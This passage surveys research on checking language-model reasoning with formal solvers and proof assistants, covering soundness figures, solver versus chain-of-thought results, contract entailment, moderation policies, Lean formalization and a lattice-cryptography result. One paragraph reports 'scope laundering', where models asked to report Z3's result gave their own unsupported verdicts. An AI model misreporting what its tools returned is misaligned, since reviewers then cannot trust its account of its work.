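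When a customer asks a question, three language models each independently translate the question and its answer, and a solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. In its strictest setting, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the rules imply the answer. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, with rules that nobody had reviewed.

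| | One translation | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 (28.0%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Other answers wrongly approved, out of 558 | 27 (4.8%) | 10 (1.8%) |

The paper's main claim is that the service exceeds 99% "soundness", which it defines as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals:

1 − 10 / 1,689 ≈ 99.4%

A system that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. Requiring agreement among the three models removed most of the wrong approvals but also almost half of the right ones, and it can't catch a misreading they all share.

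This agreement check applies to customers' questions and doesn't show reviewers which of the 1,467 rules to read first. An and colleagues leave review guided by confidence scores to future work.

There is some evidence that automatic analysis makes human reviewers more accurate. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a research tool for analyzing access policies, the rules that determine who can use which files and services in a cloud system. The tool works out exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model simplifies the description. The tool then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one and discards it if it is too far off. In a user study, these summaries raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

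The tool can measure that match because the policy is already formal. But the tool has no formal statement of what the administrator wanted, so a person still has to decide whether the policy allows the right requests.

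## What does a checkable formal step cost, and which problems allow one?

A formal step takes a reviewer's time and can lower accuracy. A language model may mistranslate a problem that it would have solved correctly in words, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell when models had to finish the formalization before starting the proof. Some problems can be only partly expressed in formulas, or depend on facts that the text never states.

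### Short and long chains of reasoning

When Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM in 2023, the solver gave GPT-4 a clear advantage over chain of thought. With newer models, that advantage has almost disappeared on the same kinds of problems. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two methods with four leading models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no repairs. If a formalization contained a syntax error, the system guessed at random.

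| Problems | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 96.4% to 98.6% | 98.6% to 98.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 99.7% to 100% | 98.7% to 99.7% |

Averaged over the three collections, the solver's effect ranged from a loss of 0.25 percentage points with Claude to a gain of 0.63 with Gemini. Logic-LM had gained 11.55 points on ProofWriter, although it could also repair its formulas.

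The ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five reasoning steps, so Wang and colleagues generated problems that need more. For each problem, a program built a chain of rules and a language model turned the rules into a story.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

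A solver applies its rules as reliably in step 17 as in step 1, so the decline in the last column must come mostly from the translation. One inconsistent predicate name can break a long chain and turn the answer into Unknown. Consistent with this, on the longest problems the solver-based system got 98% right where the correct answer was Unknown, but only 58% where it was True and 56% where it was False. Chain of thought got 94%, 43% and 29% right, respectively. When Wang and colleagues examined GPT-5's wrong answers, they found mainly faulty inferences and misread premises, not invented facts.

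They also added irrelevant facts and rules to the problems with six to nine steps. As the number of distractions grew, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% with chain of thought and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. But both methods scored lower with no distractions (78.7% and 84.0%) than with the fewest, so differences of a few points here may be chance.

Wang and colleagues call the solver's lead on these problems an upper bound, because text that began as formulas may be unusually easy to turn back into formulas. However, they discarded problems where a language model's answer differed from the solver's, and this may have favored chain of thought.

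With smaller models, the formal step can raise or lower accuracy substantially. Qwen3-32B gained 2 to 10 points on the three standard collections. GPT-5-nano reasoned well in words but wrote poor formalizations, and its accuracy on ProofWriter fell from 98.8% to 45.0%. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 almost never produced a usable formalization, because they kept solving the problem in words when the prompt asked for formulas.

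### Schedules and travel plans

In planning problems, the formal step more often lowered accuracy. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, in ordinary Python or with calls to Z3. They could revise the program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

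Direct answers were more accurate than programs in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type (the paper's abstract and results differ by one). They were better in 12 of 16 combinations with reasoning models and 4 of 8 with the others. Direct answers were consistently more accurate on trip planning, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better on meeting planning when they wrote programs.

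Programs' accuracy also dropped sharply on large problems, even though the computer does the searching. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python programs solved less than half as many of the problems with the most constraints as of those with the fewest.

The likely reason is that errors add up over constraints as they do over the sentences of a story. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per constraint would get a problem with forty constraints entirely right only about 67% of the time. In a sample that Amonkar and colleagues checked by hand, 95% of the semantic errors in Qwen3's programs were wrongly stated constraints, such as 9:16 where the text had 9:18. A person can catch such an error by comparing the program with the text.

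A reviewer may not need the program to check a schedule, though. Comparing a proposed trip with the list of flights and dates is simple, however the model found the trip. The formal step is more useful when the answer is that no plan exists or that a plan is the best possible, because a reviewer can't confirm either by checking one plan.

Writing a program did save computation, since the reasoning models usually wrote much less reasoning before a program than before a direct answer.

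All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are better at both reasoning and translation, so the gap may have changed in size, or perhaps even reversed.

### The choice of formal language

Python programs did better than Z3 programs in 15 of the 24 combinations, probably because the models' training data contained far more Python. But Python programs take more work to review, because the reviewer has to check the search procedure as well as the constraints.

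In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) tested how much the choice of formal language matters. They had GPT-4o-mini translate logic problems into two rule-based languages, Answer Set Programming and the language of the Pyke solver, and varied the amount of explanation in the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to 53.2 percentage points between settings, so a low score for a solver-based system may reflect a poor choice of language or prompt.

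Beiser and Penz argue that designers are largely free to choose the language that models write best, because a program can convert it into whatever the solver needs. They recommend meaningful names, as in Rains → WetStreet instead of p1 → p2, which also help human readers. But a reviewer may not be able to read the language that a model writes best.

### What contracts leave unsaid

A logic puzzle states everything that its answer depends on, but contracts often don't. *Know Your Limits* reports a test on ContractNLI, a collection of passages from real nondisclosure agreements, each paired with a statement that may or may not follow from the passage. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. The researchers relabeled 400 examples by a strict logical test, where P is the passage and H is the statement:

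- Entailment if P ∧ ¬H is impossible;
- Contradiction if P ∧ H is impossible;
- Neutral in all other cases.

These labels correspond to True, False and Unknown. The strict test changed 109 labels, 71 of them from Entailment to Neutral. In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. In simplified form:

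1. ∀p (MayUseFor(p) → DisclosedFor(p)) (the passage)
2. ∀p (MayUseFor(p) → StatedInAgreement(p)) (the statement)

Many readers would accept the second as a paraphrase of the first, but it doesn't follow. Suppose a company discloses its accounts to discuss a merger, and the agreement mentions only a joint venture. The recipient may then use the accounts for a purpose that the agreement doesn't state. To get from the first formula to the second, one needs an assumption:

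3. ∀p (DisclosedFor(p) → StatedInAgreement(p))

If the formalization states the assumption as formula 3, the solver returns True, and a reviewer can check that assumption against the agreement. Without formula 3, the solver returns Unknown, because the other formulas also fit the situation with the merger.

A model that reasons in words can rely on an assumption the premises don't state. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Bob is smart, smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. Claude Sonnet 4 assumed that a green person can't also be white and answered False, but the premises leave the question open. In a formalization, this assumption would appear as an extra rule that matches no sentence in the text.

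People also find it hard to identify which assumptions can be left unstated. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the contract examples. They disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled these cases.

### Fewer unfounded conclusions, more missed ones

For some statements, the researchers added variants that supplied the missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples. They then tested five models in three main settings, in which the model classified the statement directly, wrote formulas and gave its own verdict on them, or wrote formulas for Z3 to evaluate. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time.

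| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict on its formulas | Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 gave higher accuracy than direct answers only with Claude, the one model whose code always ran in the end. With DeepSeek, 23.6% of the examples had no usable code even after three rounds of repair, and these counted as wrong. These failures explain only part of the gap, because DeepSeek's accuracy on the examples with usable code was about 59% (45.3 / 0.764), still below the 68.4% it reached with direct answers.

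Using Z3 changed the kind of mistakes the models made, which overall accuracy doesn't show. When Claude answered directly, it treated a neutral statement as entailed in 20.3% of all examples. With Z3, this fell to 3.9%, but the system classified an entailed statement as neutral in 5.4% of all examples, up from 2.5%. With DeepSeek, unfounded conclusions fell from 12.1% to 1.1%, but missed ones rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. A lawyer who can follow up on an Unknown may prefer missed conclusions to unfounded ones, but not if too many are missed.

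Three of the five models score highest in the middle column, where the prompt asked for the result of running a solver but the models produced the verdict themselves. They often reported Entailment or Contradiction when running Z3 on their formulas gave Neutral. *Know Your Limits* calls this "scope laundering" and reports rates from 15.3% with GPT-OSS to 52.5% with Qwen, though Qwen's rate is 28.6% when invalid code is excluded. Such an answer may be correct, but its formulas don't support it.

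### Asking a lawyer about the missing assumption

An answer of Unknown can be a useful starting point for a reviewer. *Know Your Limits* proposes having the solver look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn Neutral into a definite answer, then asking a lawyer about only those. In the example about confidential information, the lawyer would be asked whether the agreement states every purpose for which the other party disclosed information.

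According to *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (2026), which discusses the same approach, a "yes" from the lawyer confirms an unwritten norm that the logic couldn't supply, and a "no" confirms that the contract leaves the matter open. The lawyer only has to answer a legal question, not read the whole formalization. *Know Your Limits* leaves building and testing such a tool to future work.

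The method can only suggest assumptions that fit the existing formulas. If the model has mistranslated the passage, the method may suggest an assumption that the real contract doesn't need.

### Questions that come without premises

The text of a general-knowledge question supplies no premises. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) describes a system for such questions, for example whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. One language model writes relevant facts from memory, another translates them into formulas, and a solver derives the answer.

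With Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the system answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for chain of thought. Chen attributes the gap mainly to translation. For example, a solver can't compare "1519" in one premise with "16th century" in another without further rules. However, the system lists the facts behind the answer, so a reviewer can look them up.

### Policies that mix logic and judgment

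Many documents have a clear logical structure but use terms that nobody can define in logic. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, present Logitext, a system for such documents. One of their examples is a policy for moderating online posts. In abridged form, its clauses are:

- C₁: the message addresses a group, not just an individual;
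- C₂: ethnicity, gender, nationality or a similar trait defines the group;
- C₃: the message shows bias;
- C₄: it relates to violence;
- C₅: it relates to genocide.

A message counts as disruptive (d) if

d = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅).

Someone first marks the clauses in the policy and writes the logic that connects them. When a message comes in, a language model judges whether each clause is true of it, and Z3 combines the judgments. The model can also use results from the logic when it interprets text. For example, it already has the value of C₄ ∨ C₅ when it judges whether a message expresses "a violent or genocidal intention", a phrase from another part of the policy.

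The system can also write sample messages that break the policy:

1. Z3 proposes a combination of true and false clauses that the policy classifies as disruptive.
2. The language model writes a message to match.
3. The model checks the message against the clauses and revises it if necessary.
4. If no version passes after several rounds, Z3 rules out that combination and proposes another.

This could help someone review the policy itself by showing an example of each way to break it. In the formula above, C₃, C₄ and C₅ can make a message disruptive in 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, and longer policies allow far more. Z3 can list every combination, but Oh and colleagues report that GPT-5 working alone missed over 99% of them.

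The results for classification are mixed. In repeated tests on ten legal and general language tasks, Logitext was more accurate than ordinary prompting with examples on seven. It was much less accurate on the other three, including a task about supply-chain disclosures where it got 33% right and ordinary prompting got 72%. Averaged over the ten tasks, Logitext got about 62% right and ordinary prompting about 64%. Logitext had done better on moderation policies in a smaller trial with GPT-4o, but Oh and colleagues had not yet repeated the tests on those policies.

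Some mistakes came from the formal part. For instance, the person marking up a document had treated a list of examples as a list of requirements, an error that a reviewer could correct once for all future cases. Other mistakes came from the model's judgments of single clauses, in cases where the same model reached the right answer by reading the whole text at once.

A reviewer can check the logic of d, but no formula shows why the model considered a message biased. The model's judgments may at least be consistent. When Oh and colleagues ran a small model 100 times on each of several messages, its verdict on a given clause was usually right in every run or wrong in every run. The policy's author can look for clauses that the model regularly misreads and reword them.

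### Reading a theorem without its proof

Formal logic suits mathematics much better than it suits contracts or moderation policies, because mathematicians define their terms and state their assumptions. Writing a proof in Lean is still laborious. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, including those that human authors skip as obvious, and that only a tiny fraction of mathematics was available in formal form to build on.

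Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader only has to check that the formal theorem means what was intended, but that meaning depends on every definition the theorem uses. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) illustrates this with Euclidean geometry. Before anyone can state Pythagoras's theorem, a library needs points and basic relations between them, then angles and triangles built from these. If the definition of a right angle is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

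Formal statements often contain mistakes even when people write them. Min and colleagues report that other researchers corrected 118 of the 371 problems (31.8%) in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and at least 58 of the 672 (8.6%) in PutnamBench, which is based on a university competition.

They add that no sound automatic method can compare a formal statement with ordinary text. Comparing it with a correct formal version is easier, but logical equivalence is too weak a test. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and this holds for any two theorems provable from the same axioms, so "1 + 1 = 2" counts as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

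A useful checker has to limit the facts and proof methods it uses to show that two statements match. When one such checker reported a match, it was right 98.0% of the time, but it found only 48.3% of the real matches. It could still wrongly match "n × 1 = n" with "n + 0 = n", because both are so easy to prove.

Software can reduce how much a person has to read. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built Lean Atlas, which finds the parts of a Lean project that can affect the meaning of its main theorems. In three projects that were mostly proofs, it cut the material to review by 94% to 99% on average. In a project on XMSS, a method for digital signatures, it cut only 27.3%, because most of that project consists of definitions. Proof checking therefore saves the least reading in projects that are mostly definitions.

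### What a proved theorem means for encryption

Even a correct formal statement can be hard to interpret. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*), and Lean had checked the proofs. The most prominent result concerns a new quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

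Users of these standards could not tell from the successful Lean check whether their data was safe. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. These members explained what the results meant in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The theorem describes how the attack's running time grows with n, a measure of the size of each component of the lattice. For a fixed number of components, and leaving out some smaller factors, the time is

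n^O(log n).

This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the O allows any constant multiple of log n in the exponent, and the constant makes an enormous difference in practice. With c as the constant and logarithms to base 2, the time for n = 256 would be

256^(8c) = 2^(64c).

The same formula gives about 2⁶⁴ steps for the attack if c is 1, which would be alarming, and 2¹⁰²⁴ steps if c is 16, which no computer could ever carry out.

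The panel therefore had to estimate how much computation the attack would need against the real standards, and used AI models to help. It found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA and under assumptions that favored the attacker. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far from practical.

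The standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, so the growth the theorem describes doesn't occur within them. CIRG recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, since the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

Other experts also had to explain what the proofs did not establish. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explained that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Richard DeMillo complained in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that news coverage had described the work as cracking advanced encryption. He also pointed out that a formally correct proof need not match every claim in the published papers, citing a file named "departures" in Anthropic's collection of the proofs.

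The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. The important question for the standards is whether they can reduce the computation it needs at n = 256, which the theorem does not settle.
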